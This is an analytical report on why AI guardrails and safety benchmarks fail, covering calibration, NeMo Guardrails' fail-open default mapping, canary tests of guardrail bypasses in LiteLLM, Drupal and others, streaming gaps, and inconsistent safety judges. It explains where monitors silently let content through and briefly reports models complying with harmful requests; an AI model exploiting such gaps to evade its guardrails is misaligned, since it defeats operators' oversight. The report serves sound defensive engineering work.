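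The versions with scores calibrated on the first benchmark still wrongly flagged 17.4 and 19.5 per cent of safe items on the second. If Eastmere's threshold shifted in the same way, the chatbot would block about 1,700 harmless messages a week instead of 500.

Rewording the prompt can also change the score. Weng and colleagues reworded their classification prompt in 15 ways without changing the task, and scores for the same item had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. They also cite Hu's tests, in which paraphrasing the moderation policy changed the false alarm rate by up to 48 percentage points. An integrator who tidies up the wording of a guardrail's prompt should therefore recheck the threshold.

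Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured what happens when developers treat a score as a probability. System One models return a decision score instead of writing text, and their makers present the scores as probabilities. If such a score were exactly calibrated, developers who wanted at most 15 per cent of the content they let through to be harmful could set the threshold at 0.15. Each item that passed would have less than a 15 per cent chance of being harmful, so on average less than 15 per cent of the passed content would be harmful.

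With this threshold, only 3.3 per cent of what the model Jev let through on one set of user prompts was harmful, but it also blocked 31 per cent of the harmless prompts. On another set, 20.8 per cent of what it let through was harmful. Across all the models, risk limits and six datasets, this method exceeded the limit in 42 per cent of the cases where the researchers could measure the risk, by as much as 73 percentage points. Two of the datasets concern document search, and in most of the six about half the items are positive, so these rates do not carry over to a live chatbot. But they show that the same threshold on the same model can be too strict for one set of prompts and too loose for another.

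### Scores that are almost always 0 or 1

With some guards, an integrator can change almost nothing by adjusting the score threshold. A reasoning guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and the score is the probability of the verdict word. The reasoning has probably determined the verdict by then, so the score is close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8 per cent of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1, so thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 would give nearly the same decisions. When the guard was required to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

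Running such a guard several times and counting the verdicts would not help much, because repeated runs changed the verdict on only 2.5 per cent of text items. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent after temperature scaling.

Na's finding warrants caution because Na tested only one reasoning guard and was promoting a rival to it. Hu found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, so reasoning does not always make calibration worse. But a low ECE does not guarantee that a guard produces enough intermediate scores for tuning. Integrators can check whether it does in minutes by plotting the scores for a few hundred of their own messages.

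### Tuning a threshold on local data

A threshold only separates higher scores from lower ones, so a developer with labelled examples from their own application can find the value that works best, whether or not the scores are probabilities. In the squared example, they would arrive at 0.25 without knowing about the squaring. An experienced developer might therefore think the distinction matters little.

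Messoudi and Mansar's results largely support this reply. For each dataset, they also used labelled examples to choose the most permissive threshold that stayed within the risk limit on those examples. On new examples, this method exceeded the limit in 51.7 per cent of cases. That was more often than when trusting the score, but the average excess was much smaller, at 1.2 percentage points compared with 7.1. One would expect a threshold chosen right at the limit to go slightly over it about half the time.

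A more cautious method, Learn Then Test, accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows that the risk is probably within the limit. The risk exceeded the limit in 7.8 per cent of the cases where the method produced a measurable result, but in 129 of 282 cases the method found no acceptable threshold.

Local tuning requires enough labelled data, and harmful messages are rare in most applications. Even if a sample of passed messages contains no harmful ones, it must include at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) messages, where α is the highest acceptable share of harmful messages and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 5 per cent and δ at 10 per cent, that is 45 messages. If Eastmere wanted no more than 0.1 per cent of passed messages to be harmful, at the same δ, somebody would have to read at least 2,302 and find none harmful.

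The labelled messages must also resemble those the guardrail will receive later. This condition was not met when Weng and colleagues applied their thresholds to a second benchmark. A benefits deadline, a new group of users or a deliberate attack could likewise make Eastmere's messages differ from the labelled ones. The scoring method must also stay the same, so the integrator has to pin the detector's version and keep the prompt fixed, or repeat the tuning after each change.

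Where these conditions hold, an uncalibrated score is good enough for blocking messages and for choosing which ones a person should review. When Na's guard referred the half of its cases it was least confident about to someone else, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. That result depends only on how the cases rank by confidence. Calibration still matters to a team that has no labelled data or that compares scores from different detectors. It also matters if Eastmere's developers want to estimate how many harmful messages got through by adding up the scores of those that passed, because the sum is a valid estimate only if each score is the probability that a message on Eastmere is harmful.

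## How a detector's result becomes a decision, and where the link breaks

Even a well-tuned threshold protects nobody unless code acts on the result. During detection, a detector judges a text. During enforcement, the application withholds the text, changes it or lets it through. Different people often write the code for these two steps, and whoever connects them has to know whether a result such as `True` means "safe" or "harmful", so the detector's developers have to choose a convention and document it.

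### The former default rule in NeMo Guardrails

In NeMo Guardrails, an integrator can write a check as a Python function, which NVIDIA calls an action. An action could return almost any kind of value, and unless the integrator specified otherwise, the framework converted that value into a decision by a default rule. According to NVIDIA's reference page *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, the framework blocked False and any number below 0.5. It allowed True, all other numbers, and every other kind of result.

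The rule for numbers suits a safety score, where higher is safer. Many detectors return a risk score, where higher is more harmful. Suppose Eastmere's developers had written an action that checked the chatbot's replies and passed on the detector's answer unchanged:

| What the action returned | What the detector meant | Decision under the default rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | High risk | Allow |
| 0.02 | Low risk | Block |
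| `True` | Harmful content found | Allow |
| `False` | Nothing found | Block |
| `{"is_match": true}` | A forbidden pattern matched | Allow |
| `{"is_match": false}` | No pattern matched | Allow |
| `"unsafe"` | Unsafe | Allow |

The developers would soon have noticed the mistake with the risk score. Most replies are harmless and score close to 0, so the chatbot would have refused to answer almost everything, starting with the first test message. The same goes for a detector that returns True for harmful content. But a structured result such as `{"is_match": true}` was neither a Boolean nor a number, so the framework allowed the reply whatever the result contained, and the chatbot would have seemed to work normally.

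Developers could replace the default rule with their own function through the `output_mapping` parameter. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.action*, that function had to return True if the output was not safe. This was the opposite of the action's own return value, where True meant the output was safe.

NVIDIA documented this, but not in one place. The parameter table in *Creating Custom Actions*, part of the guide for version 0.21.0, gave only the default's function name, `default_output_mapping`. An example in *Configuring Custom Actions* returned False if a message contained "spam" or "phishing" and True otherwise, which fits the default rule. A developer could copy that example and get a working check without learning that the rule existed, then later replace the word list with a detector that returned a structured result.

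NVIDIA's own developers made this kind of mistake. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* says integrators can use regular expressions (text patterns) to detect and block content in user inputs, bot outputs and retrieved documents. But in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) ran a version in which the detector found a forbidden pattern in an output and returned `is_match=true`, yet the framework still allowed the output because the detector had no mapping function to turn that result into a block. The repaired version has one, which returns True (blocked) when a pattern matches, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*.

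The catalogue page described what the check was supposed to do, but the software fell short of it, so this was not documentation drift. An integrator who read the page carefully would still have been misled.

### An explicit decision

NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* documentation, from August 2026, describes a replacement for the default rule. An action that makes a safety decision returns a `RailOutcome` of `allow`, `block` or `transform`. `transform` replaces the text, for example with a version that has personal data removed. The framework no longer infers a decision from a Boolean, a number or a structured result. NVIDIA lists this as a breaking change in version 0.24.0, and passing the old `output_mapping` parameter now raises a `TypeError`.

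NVIDIA gives two reasons for having an action name its decision when it returns it. First, the meaning is explicit wherever the software uses the result, so no convention is needed for whether True means safe or blocked. Second, the decision is separate from its presentation. A block outcome contains no refusal message, because the wording comes from the flow, a script that controls how the chatbot responds. An action can attach a reason and supporting data such as scores, but NVIDIA tells developers not to base the decision on that data.

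An integrator can still get the migration wrong. The `TypeError` appears only if the code passes the old parameter, so developers who relied on the default rule won't see it. They have to find the change in the release notes or the guide.

The flow also needs updating to test `$result.is_blocked`. An old flow may refuse only when the result is False, and Python normally treats an object as true in a yes-or-no test. Unless NVIDIA has guarded against this, an old flow that receives the new object might never refuse.

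Copying NVIDIA's migration example could also change a threshold by accident. The example blocks replies with a safety score below 0.7, while the old default blocked those below 0.5, so a developer who copies it unchanged will start blocking replies that score between 0.5 and 0.7. A developer who copies it for a risk score will still block low-risk replies instead of high-risk ones, though a colleague can now see the comparison and the word `block` on adjacent lines.

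Version 0.24.0 also fixed several places where a check that did not work counted as a pass. IORails, one of the framework's engines for running checks, treated some answers it could not parse as successful content-safety checks, and now reports the error. A separate service for checking messages returned a passing result when the requested checks could not run on the messages supplied, and now returns an error code. These fixes matter as much as the new return type, because `RailOutcome` has no value for "not examined". An action that cannot reach its detector still has to allow, block or raise an error, and its author has to choose which.

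### Testing the whole path with a harmless marker

Liao looked for similar breaks in other frameworks by examining public repairs with canary tests. A canary test sends a harmless, known marker along one path and checks what happens to it. The marker might be a made-up credential, the name of a forbidden tool or a word that matches a pattern. Liao ran each test on the version just before a repair (the parent) and on the repaired version.

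Each test checks whether the marker reached the guardrail and, where the guardrail is supposed to act, whether it blocked, paused or changed anything. In the NeMo case, the parent passed the first check and failed the second.

The marker has to appear only in the place that the repair affected. Suppose an application can send text in the `messages` field or the newer `input` field, and the guardrail reads only `messages`. If the tester puts the marker in both fields, the guardrail catches it and the test passes even though `input` is unprotected. The marker can be obvious, since the test doesn't measure how well the detector recognises difficult content.

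Liao counted a case only if the parent had a relevant guardrail that ran, there was evidence that the guardrail was meant to cover the marker, the parent missed the marker, and the repaired version caught it. The rule excluded crashes and any parent that failed closed.

Eighteen cases met these conditions, across 11 groups of projects. Four were in LiteLLM, which connects applications to many different models, three in the testing tool Promptfoo, and two each in NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Seven other projects had one each. Twelve of the cases were in Python code and the other six in TypeScript, Java or C#. Liao sorted them by the first link that broke:

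| Family | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence was attached to a different object from the one the guardrail read | 5 |
| Adapter | The detector gave a positive result, but nothing connected it to an action | 5 |
| Authority | Two records described the same event, and the guardrail relied on the wrong one | 4 |
| Surface | The application supported a new kind of input or output that the guardrail did not examine in time | 4 |

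Invariant, which checks the actions of AI agents against a policy, had a carrier failure. An agent's request to use a tool was nested inside a message, but the software had labelled only the message as a whole "pending". The analyser found the forbidden request, then discarded the finding because the request did not seem to be pending. Authority failures can occur when a tool request is represented in both a structured record and ordinary text, and the guardrail reads harmless text instead of the request in the structured record. Surface failures can affect images, new request formats and replies that arrive in pieces.

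In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure reached a point where the software was supposed to act. Five of these let through content that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote. In three, a tool ran or a task continued after it should have stopped. In the other six, a configured safety hook, limit or rule update had no effect. One of the 14 showed its consequence only in a synthetic component, not in a real application. In the remaining four cases, evidence failed to reach a verifier or safety prompt (three cases) or a monitoring channel (one case).

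Ordinary tests would probably not have found these failures. Liao compared the full canary test with partial ones on five representative cases, and ordinary functional checks passed in all five. Checking only whether the guardrail detected the marker missed the faults in NeMo Guardrails and Haystack, another application framework, because both faults occurred after detection.

The study provides very little evidence of how common such failures are. Liao searched for suspicious repairs and kept those that could be reproduced reliably, so the sample contains only problems that somebody had noticed and fixed. A check of 55 randomly chosen merged pull requests found no cases, but that is still compatible with a rate of about one in 20. A later search of 300 recently closed pull requests, 186 of them merged, found 27 with relevant terms. Liao excluded 23 of these, left three unresolved and confirmed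 one.

The study also does not show that updates broke guardrails that used to work. Liao tested no version earlier than the failing one, and explicitly does not claim that any of the 18 checks had once worked. Nine cases concern protections that the parent was already meant to provide. Eight are gaps in coverage, where developers had added a new kind of input or output but not yet extended an existing policy to it. Liao puts the last case in neither group.

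### What a documented contract could have prevented

All 18 cases needed a change to the software, so none was purely a documentation fault. But a clear contract stating what one component must supply and how the next will interpret it might have prevented some of them. Liao did not assess this and describes only a few cases in detail, so any count of such cases is a rough judgement.

Better documentation would most likely have helped with the adapter failures. A developer who knows that the framework allows every structured result unless a mapping function blocks it has a clear reason to add one. Documentation may also have helped with the authority failures, because it can specify which of two records governs a decision. Together these make at most nine cases, and the real number is probably lower, since one authority problem that Liao mentions, in which an internal copy of an agent replaced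 its public identity, seems more like an ordinary bug.

For the four surface failures, documentation could have warned integrators of the gap but not fixed it. If a guardrail's documentation lists every field it examines, a developer can see that images or a new request format are missing and add another check. Documentation is least likely to have helped with the five carrier failures. Integrators could not reasonably have known where Invariant attached its labels, and a test would have helped the maintainers more than documentation.

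A correct description is not enough to make a guardrail work as intended. To establish what each guardrail was meant to do, Liao relied mainly on existing tests in eight cases, discussions of the problem in five, configuration or documented behaviour in four, and the handling of an equivalent input in one. In the four cases that relied on configuration or documentation, the intended behaviour was already clear, but the software failed to deliver it. NeMo's default rule was also documented, but NVIDIA still released a detector that did not allow for it. This is a good argument for `RailOutcome`, which puts the contract into the software so that an action that breaks it can cause an error.

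### A Drupal check that always passed

A simpler defect occurred in the AI module of Drupal, a system for building websites. The module can run guardrails before and after the model generates a reply, and one built-in guardrail searches text for a regular expression. In March 2026, ajv009 reported that this guardrail checked users' messages correctly but passed every reply without checking it (*RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*). According to a comment in the code, the guardrail "only processes input, not output", but administrators could still assign it to replies, and the site gave no error.

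A ready-made configuration, or recipe, for protecting personal data revealed the problem. It installs patterns for email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and bank account numbers, and applies all four before and after generation. On the recipe's page, breidert writes that personal data "is blocked in both directions". But if the model had included somebody's email address in a reply, the site would have displayed it.

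The recipe's author had little documentation to work from. In *Add documentation for the Guardrails system*, marcus_johansson wrote that the system had no documentation "at all", so site builders did not know how to configure it. Drupal's *Tags*, the project's list of releases, shows that the maintainers added some in version 1.3.3 and fixed the defect in versions 1.3.5 and 1.4.0, so for a time the software had documentation but still had the defect. The recipe requires version `^1.3` of the module, which includes 1.3 releases from before the fix, so a site could meet the requirement and have no protection on replies.

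*Issue #3580690 by ajv009* describes the repair, which makes the guardrail search the reply for the pattern and adds tests for matching and clean text. The tests are important because the old code would have passed any test that used only harmless replies. Version 1.3.3 also repaired a guardrail that restricts conversations to certain topics. It could be bypassed silently because the topic comparison was case-sensitive, so the comparison could have failed even if the language model had identified the topic correctly.

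In *Guardrails*, part of Drupal's current documentation, the minimal example for developers limits the length of a user's message. Its output function always returns `PassResult`, with the explanation "Output check not applicable." That is correct for a limit on what users type, but a developer who copies the example and replaces only the input check will recreate the defect that ajv009 reported.

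The example also returns `PassResult` both when a message is within the limit and when there is no text to check. The attached explanations differ, but a program that uses only the result type cannot determine whether any text was checked.

The other feature is a result called `StopResult`, which does not always block content. Each `StopResult` has a score, 1.0 by default, and the software blocks the content only if the scores from all the guardrails in a set add up to at least the set's stop threshold. The personal-data recipe has a threshold of 0.8, so one match with the default score is enough. But if a developer added a guardrail with a score of 0.4 to that set, it could find a violation and the content would still pass unless other guardrails contributed at least 0.4. Drupal documents this scoring clearly, and it lets a site combine several weak signals, but many people would expect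 a block from the name alone.

### Results that the application must act on

OpenAI's moderation service leaves enforcement to the developer. A developer who requests moderation along with a reply gets one result for the user's input and one for the model's output. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

All five code samples for this feature print the results without making such a decision. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who adds a line to display the reply will have a chatbot that records harmful content and still shows it.

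The decision depends on two results from OpenAI, one for the input and one for the output. Each can be flagged, clean or an error, which makes nine combinations, five of which include an error. A flagged input with a clean output may mean that the model refused a harmful request. A clean input can also come with a flagged output, because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself trigger a flag. If Eastmere's developers withheld every flagged reply, they might occasionally hide a sensible warning.

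When a developer forgets to handle errors, the result can depend on the programming language. In JavaScript, reading a field that doesn't exist gives an empty value, which counts as false. If the error contains no `flagged` field, a program that withholds a reply only when `flagged` is true will display the reply, so the guardrail fails open even though nobody chose that behavior. In many other languages, the same mistake would stop the program. OpenAI's Java sample, the most careful of the five, also stops if the moderation result is missing, has an unexpected type or contains no flag.

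The contract also includes which content the detector checks. When a model uses tools, OpenAI moderates the arguments sent to them and the results they return, if these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names, descriptions or schemas. A developer who loads tool descriptions from an outside source therefore needs a separate check for them. With a similarly explicit list, integrators could have anticipated some of Liao's surface failures.

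### Replies that appear before the decision

When a reply is streamed, a correct detector result and a correct decision can still come too late. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the full reply, so an application has to either hold back the text until then, which removes the benefit of streaming, or delete it after a resident may have read it.

The other two tools have had similar limits. In NeMo Guardrails, a `transform` decision does not apply to streamed output. An action might find a phone number in a reply and return a version without it, but a resident reading the streamed reply would presumably still see the number. A developer who tests the action without streaming would see the number removed. For streamed replies, `block` is the safer decision, and since version 0.24.0 IORails also blocks them if the action fails.

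Drupal's repaired regular-expression check lets streamed replies through without searching them, because the full text is not yet available. In *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, marcus_johansson explained that guardrails that waited for the full text either ran after the user had already received everything or caused a delay that defeated the purpose of streaming.

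Drupal added a compromise in version 1.4.0. In marcus_johansson's proposal, a guardrail has a start pattern and a stop pattern. When the start pattern appears in the stream, the software holds back the text until the stop pattern appears or the reply ends. The guardrail then releases, suppresses or rewrites that passage. All other text reaches the user without delay, so the guardrail examines a harmful passage only if it begins with text matching the start pattern.

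## The same faults in evaluation tools

Faults in evaluation tools matter too, because people use the results to decide which guardrail to buy and whether to release a system. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that AI companies cite safety benchmarks in the documents they publish with new models, auditors use them when advising on deployment, and risk assessments under frameworks such as the EU AI Act increasingly draw on them.

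Suppose Eastmere's developers choose between two guardrails by reading a published comparison. If the comparison is wrong, they could end up with the weaker product even if they install it correctly and tune its threshold carefully. Checking their own configuration would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in someone else's test.

### The Perspective API

The Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity, or roughly, rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) described it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter models' training text in another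 29.

Jigsaw documented the service better than most companies do, with model cards and advice on thresholds. But it retrained the model under the same name without providing a changelog or a way to pin a version. It warned in its announcements group that it could not announce every update. The documentation also omitted that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues mention. A researcher who submitted a long reply with an insult in its last line could get a low score and no sign that the service had ignored the insult.

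*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the retraining's effect on published results. The researchers started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 passages used to test whether a model continues a text in a toxic way. Its creators had scored the passages before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same passages in February 2023, the number of prompts above the 0.5 threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent (the paper gives 49).

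They then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, Stanford's public comparison of language models. HELM had kept the toxicity scores from the time each model joined. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank, so at least 11 moved up or down although their own results were the same. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` rose from 35th to 23rd place. HELM was only about six months old. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone choosing from the top of the list would have been fairly safe. (Pozzobon and colleagues worked for Cohere, whose models held the first places.)

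Reusing old scores can also make a new method look better than it should against older ones. UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, had a worst-case toxicity of 33.2 per cent in a paper published a few months earlier and 23.6 per cent after rescoring. The original comparison reused older techniques' scores from an earlier paper. Later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so the newly scored technique had an advantage. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything at the same time, UDDIA compared less well with other techniques than in the original paper.

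Rescoring only part of the data creates a different error. Tests with RealToxicityPrompts report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If researchers rescore a model's output but keep the 2020 prompt labels, about half of the "toxic" prompts are ones the newer version scores as mild. The model then looks less toxic than it would if the labels and scores came from the same version.

Researchers will soon be unable to fix any of these faults by rescoring. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests in February 2026 and offers no direct migration support. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, with record identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers can use these scores for historical comparison, but they can't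 use them to evaluate a new model's output.

In late October 2026, the last line of Google's own guide to Gemini's safety settings still directed readers to the Perspective API as an example of products that contribute to safety solutions. A developer who followed that advice would have found a service that had been closed to new requests for eight months and was due to shut down in about two months. The link was presumably useful when Google added it, so this is ordinary documentation drift.

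Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both reproducible results and a clear statement of what it measures. They criticise OpenAI's moderation service for having only a model name that can point to different versions over time, but they overlook the dated name that OpenAI also lists.

### Three scores for one exam

Perspective's scores changed over time. Two evaluation harnesses can also give different scores for the same model on the same day, because they differ in how they set up the prompt and what they count as an answer.

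The best-known example is a dispute from 2023 over MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face, in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, ran the exam with three pieces of software that all claimed to implement it:

| Software | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
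|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The most probable of the letters A to D | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| HELM | The letter the model writes | 0.637 | 0.571 |
| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | The most probable full answer, letter and text | 0.488 | 0.527 |

LLaMA ranks ahead with the first two and behind with the third. The original code gives the mark to a model that would have written "Zygote", as long as it assigns the right letter a higher probability than the other three. HELM would mark that answer wrong. The prompts also differed. The EleutherAI harness left out the line naming the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. Hugging Face did not test the prompt and the scoring method separately, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

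EleutherAI's contributors later changed their code to match the original. This made new results comparable with Meta's, but not with the leaderboard's old ones, which were also labeled MMLU. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized model makers for still using non-standard prompts. Stanford responded by publishing every prompt and prediction with its results.

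### Five judges for the same replies

Most safety benchmarks use another language model, the judge, to decide whether a reply is harmful, and give it instructions on what to look for. Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five benchmarks whose harm categories all came from the usage policies of major AI providers. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, meaning the judge and its instructions, and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. They generated each reply only once and gave it to all five scorers, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring.

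With the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the five scorers gave these results:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | about 29% |
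| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A company could truthfully report that its models gave unsafe replies to 12 per cent of these prompts while a critic truthfully reported 97 per cent, so neither figure means much without the scorer's definition of "unsafe". An integrator who wants to keep a chatbot off certain subjects might prefer the broad definition, while one worried about the chatbot giving working instructions for a crime needs the narrow one.

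Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. Gemma-2 ranked among the three safest models in every comparison, but a model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking. So a buyer can probably trust these benchmarks to separate a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but many real choices are between models in the middle, where the order depended on the scorer.

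The wording of a judge's instructions affects the results even when the judge and the definition of harm stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, depending on the version. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet with one wording (7.9 against 5.8 per cent) but a lower one with another (15.0 against 16.8 per cent).

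Most of that variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the set. Their harmful rate changed by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. A council concerned about threats and fraud could therefore largely ignore the problem if the benchmark reports each category separately. Zhang had no human ratings for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right.

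Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word, can also change the result. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying 7.8 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. The paper recommends testing each prompt at least three times.

Three attempts are still too few to find rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in 20, and each attempt is independent, three attempts have a 14 per cent chance of catching it. A user who tries ten times has a 40 per cent chance of getting the harmful answer. A test at temperature 0 may also be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves at temperature 1. A developer who copies a benchmark's sample command may not notice which temperature it sets.

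### Invented scores for guards that return only labels

Guardrails are also hard to compare because some return a score and others return only a word. To rank them together, researchers have to convert the words into numbers.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with several guards, including Llama Guard. They gave Llama Guard's "safe" verdicts a safety score of 0.9, "unsafe" verdicts without a category 0.1, and "unsafe" verdicts with a category 0.05. The lower score for verdicts with a category makes sense only if a guard is more certain when it names one, which may not be true.

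One of the researchers' main measures was the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection. They adjusted the threshold until the guard caught 95 per cent of the harmful prompts, then measured the share of safe prompts it wrongly flagged. This works for a guard that produces many different scores, but a guard with only two or three labels allows very few threshold settings.

Suppose a guard catches 94 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones. To reach 95 per cent, its threshold has to rise above 0.9, the score given to every "safe" verdict. The guard then flags everything, so its false positive rate is 100 per cent. A rival that catches 95 per cent of harmful prompts has a false positive rate of 60 per cent. A developer who chose by this measure would buy the rival, which would block almost 6,000 harmless messages out of Eastmere's 10,000 a week, instead of about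 200.

Ganguly and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.0000 for Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and another guard, WildGuard, on each of six toxicity datasets. This means that none of them caught 95 per cent of the harmful prompts at its normal setting, although read literally it means that they flagged every safe prompt. When the researchers calculated a score from the logits of the same Llama Guard 3 model, its rate fell to between 0.49 and 0.83.

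WildGuard looks better when judged by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item as riskier than a random safe one, with ties counting half. On one hate speech dataset, its AUROC was 0.851, slightly better than the 0.838 of Llama Guard 3 with logits, but its false positive rate was 100 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for Llama Guard.

The same problem may explain a result that puzzled Ganguly and colleagues. The safe prompts in OR-Bench are chosen because models tend to refuse them, so they should cause more false alarms than usual. Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of only 14.8 per cent on them, and the researchers suggest that it may be overfitted to that dataset. But when a guard returns labels, its reported rate stays at 100 per cent until it catches enough harmful prompts, then drops to its real false positive rate. A modest improvement in detection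 could therefore have produced the whole change.

These two measures depend only on the order of the scores, so the exact values 0.9 and 0.1 do not affect them, but they would greatly affect a test of calibration. If 90 per cent of a guard's "safe" verdicts were right, assigning them a score of 0.9 would make them look perfectly calibrated and assigning 0.99 would make them look overconfident, even though the researcher chose both numbers.

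To their credit, Ganguly and colleagues included the version with logits and listed the invented values in an appendix. Their own detector still had far fewer false positives than that version on all six datasets, with rates of 2 to 19 per cent for its better variant. They give no such version for WildGuard, so its figure of 100 per cent does not show how often it would block a harmless message. Reporting the detection rate and false positive rate at each guard's normal setting would avoid the problem.

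### A test through the developer interface

A test can also measure a different product from the one people use. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that they had analysed 151,872 answers by late October.

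McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that 5.9 per cent of all answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

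Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers said they got comparable results on the web. If they are right, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, but "comparable" could cover a sizeable difference. Running the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing the two error rates would settle it.

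Anthropic's objection matters less to developers than to voters. Eastmere's chatbot would use the API, so a test through the API, without the public website's safeguards, may be the better guide to what residents would see. The chatbot's developers would also need documentation that states which safeguards apply to which interface, because someone who has seen Claude handle election questions well on the web could easily assume that the API comes with the same protections.

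For the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), an earlier team tested models through developer interfaces and warned that these don't always give the same answers as the web versions. Experts rated half of the answers in the test inaccurate.

Such figures also depend on what is counted as a fault. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English, about twice the 13.9 per cent in the test that NPR covered. But 16 points of that were answers that ISD considered incomplete or unclear, and about 12 per cent of answers were inaccurate or outdated. The close match between 12 and 13.9 per cent may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different questions. Still, a reader who compared only the headline figures would have thought that the studies disagreed badly.

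### Recording the settings

Several projects now record evaluation settings in a more standard form. EleutherAI's harness, the one from the MMLU dispute, gives every test a version number. Contributors raise the number whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones, and they record the date and reason. If the leaderboard had used these version numbers in 2023, the two kinds of MMLU score would at least have had different labels.

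HELM Safety, Stanford's comparison of models on safety tests, has numbered releases and published judges' scores for each item. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) could therefore identify the two judge models in version 1.17.0 and apply its own stricter rule, under which a reply passed only if both judges gave it full marks. One judge's name includes a date, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, but the name of the other, a version of Llama 3.1, does not.

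*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard way to describe an AI agent's harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls its work. A benchmark report would name the model together with its harness configuration, task environment, resource budget and evaluation protocol, and would record any changes made during a run. The paper mentions evaluations that a developer ran without the safeguards used in its deployed products, and warns against generalising from the result.

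Hartmann and colleagues want every evaluation to record its model, dataset and metric in a citable, versioned format that the research community agrees on. Such a record is necessary, but it would have missed several of the faults above. It could list the correct model but omit the interface the testers used and the safeguards that were active. It could list the metric as "false positive rate at 95 per cent detection" but leave out that the scores came from labels. Unless it included the full text of the judge's instructions, as Zhang recommends, it would also lack a setting that moved one model's result by 24 percentage points.

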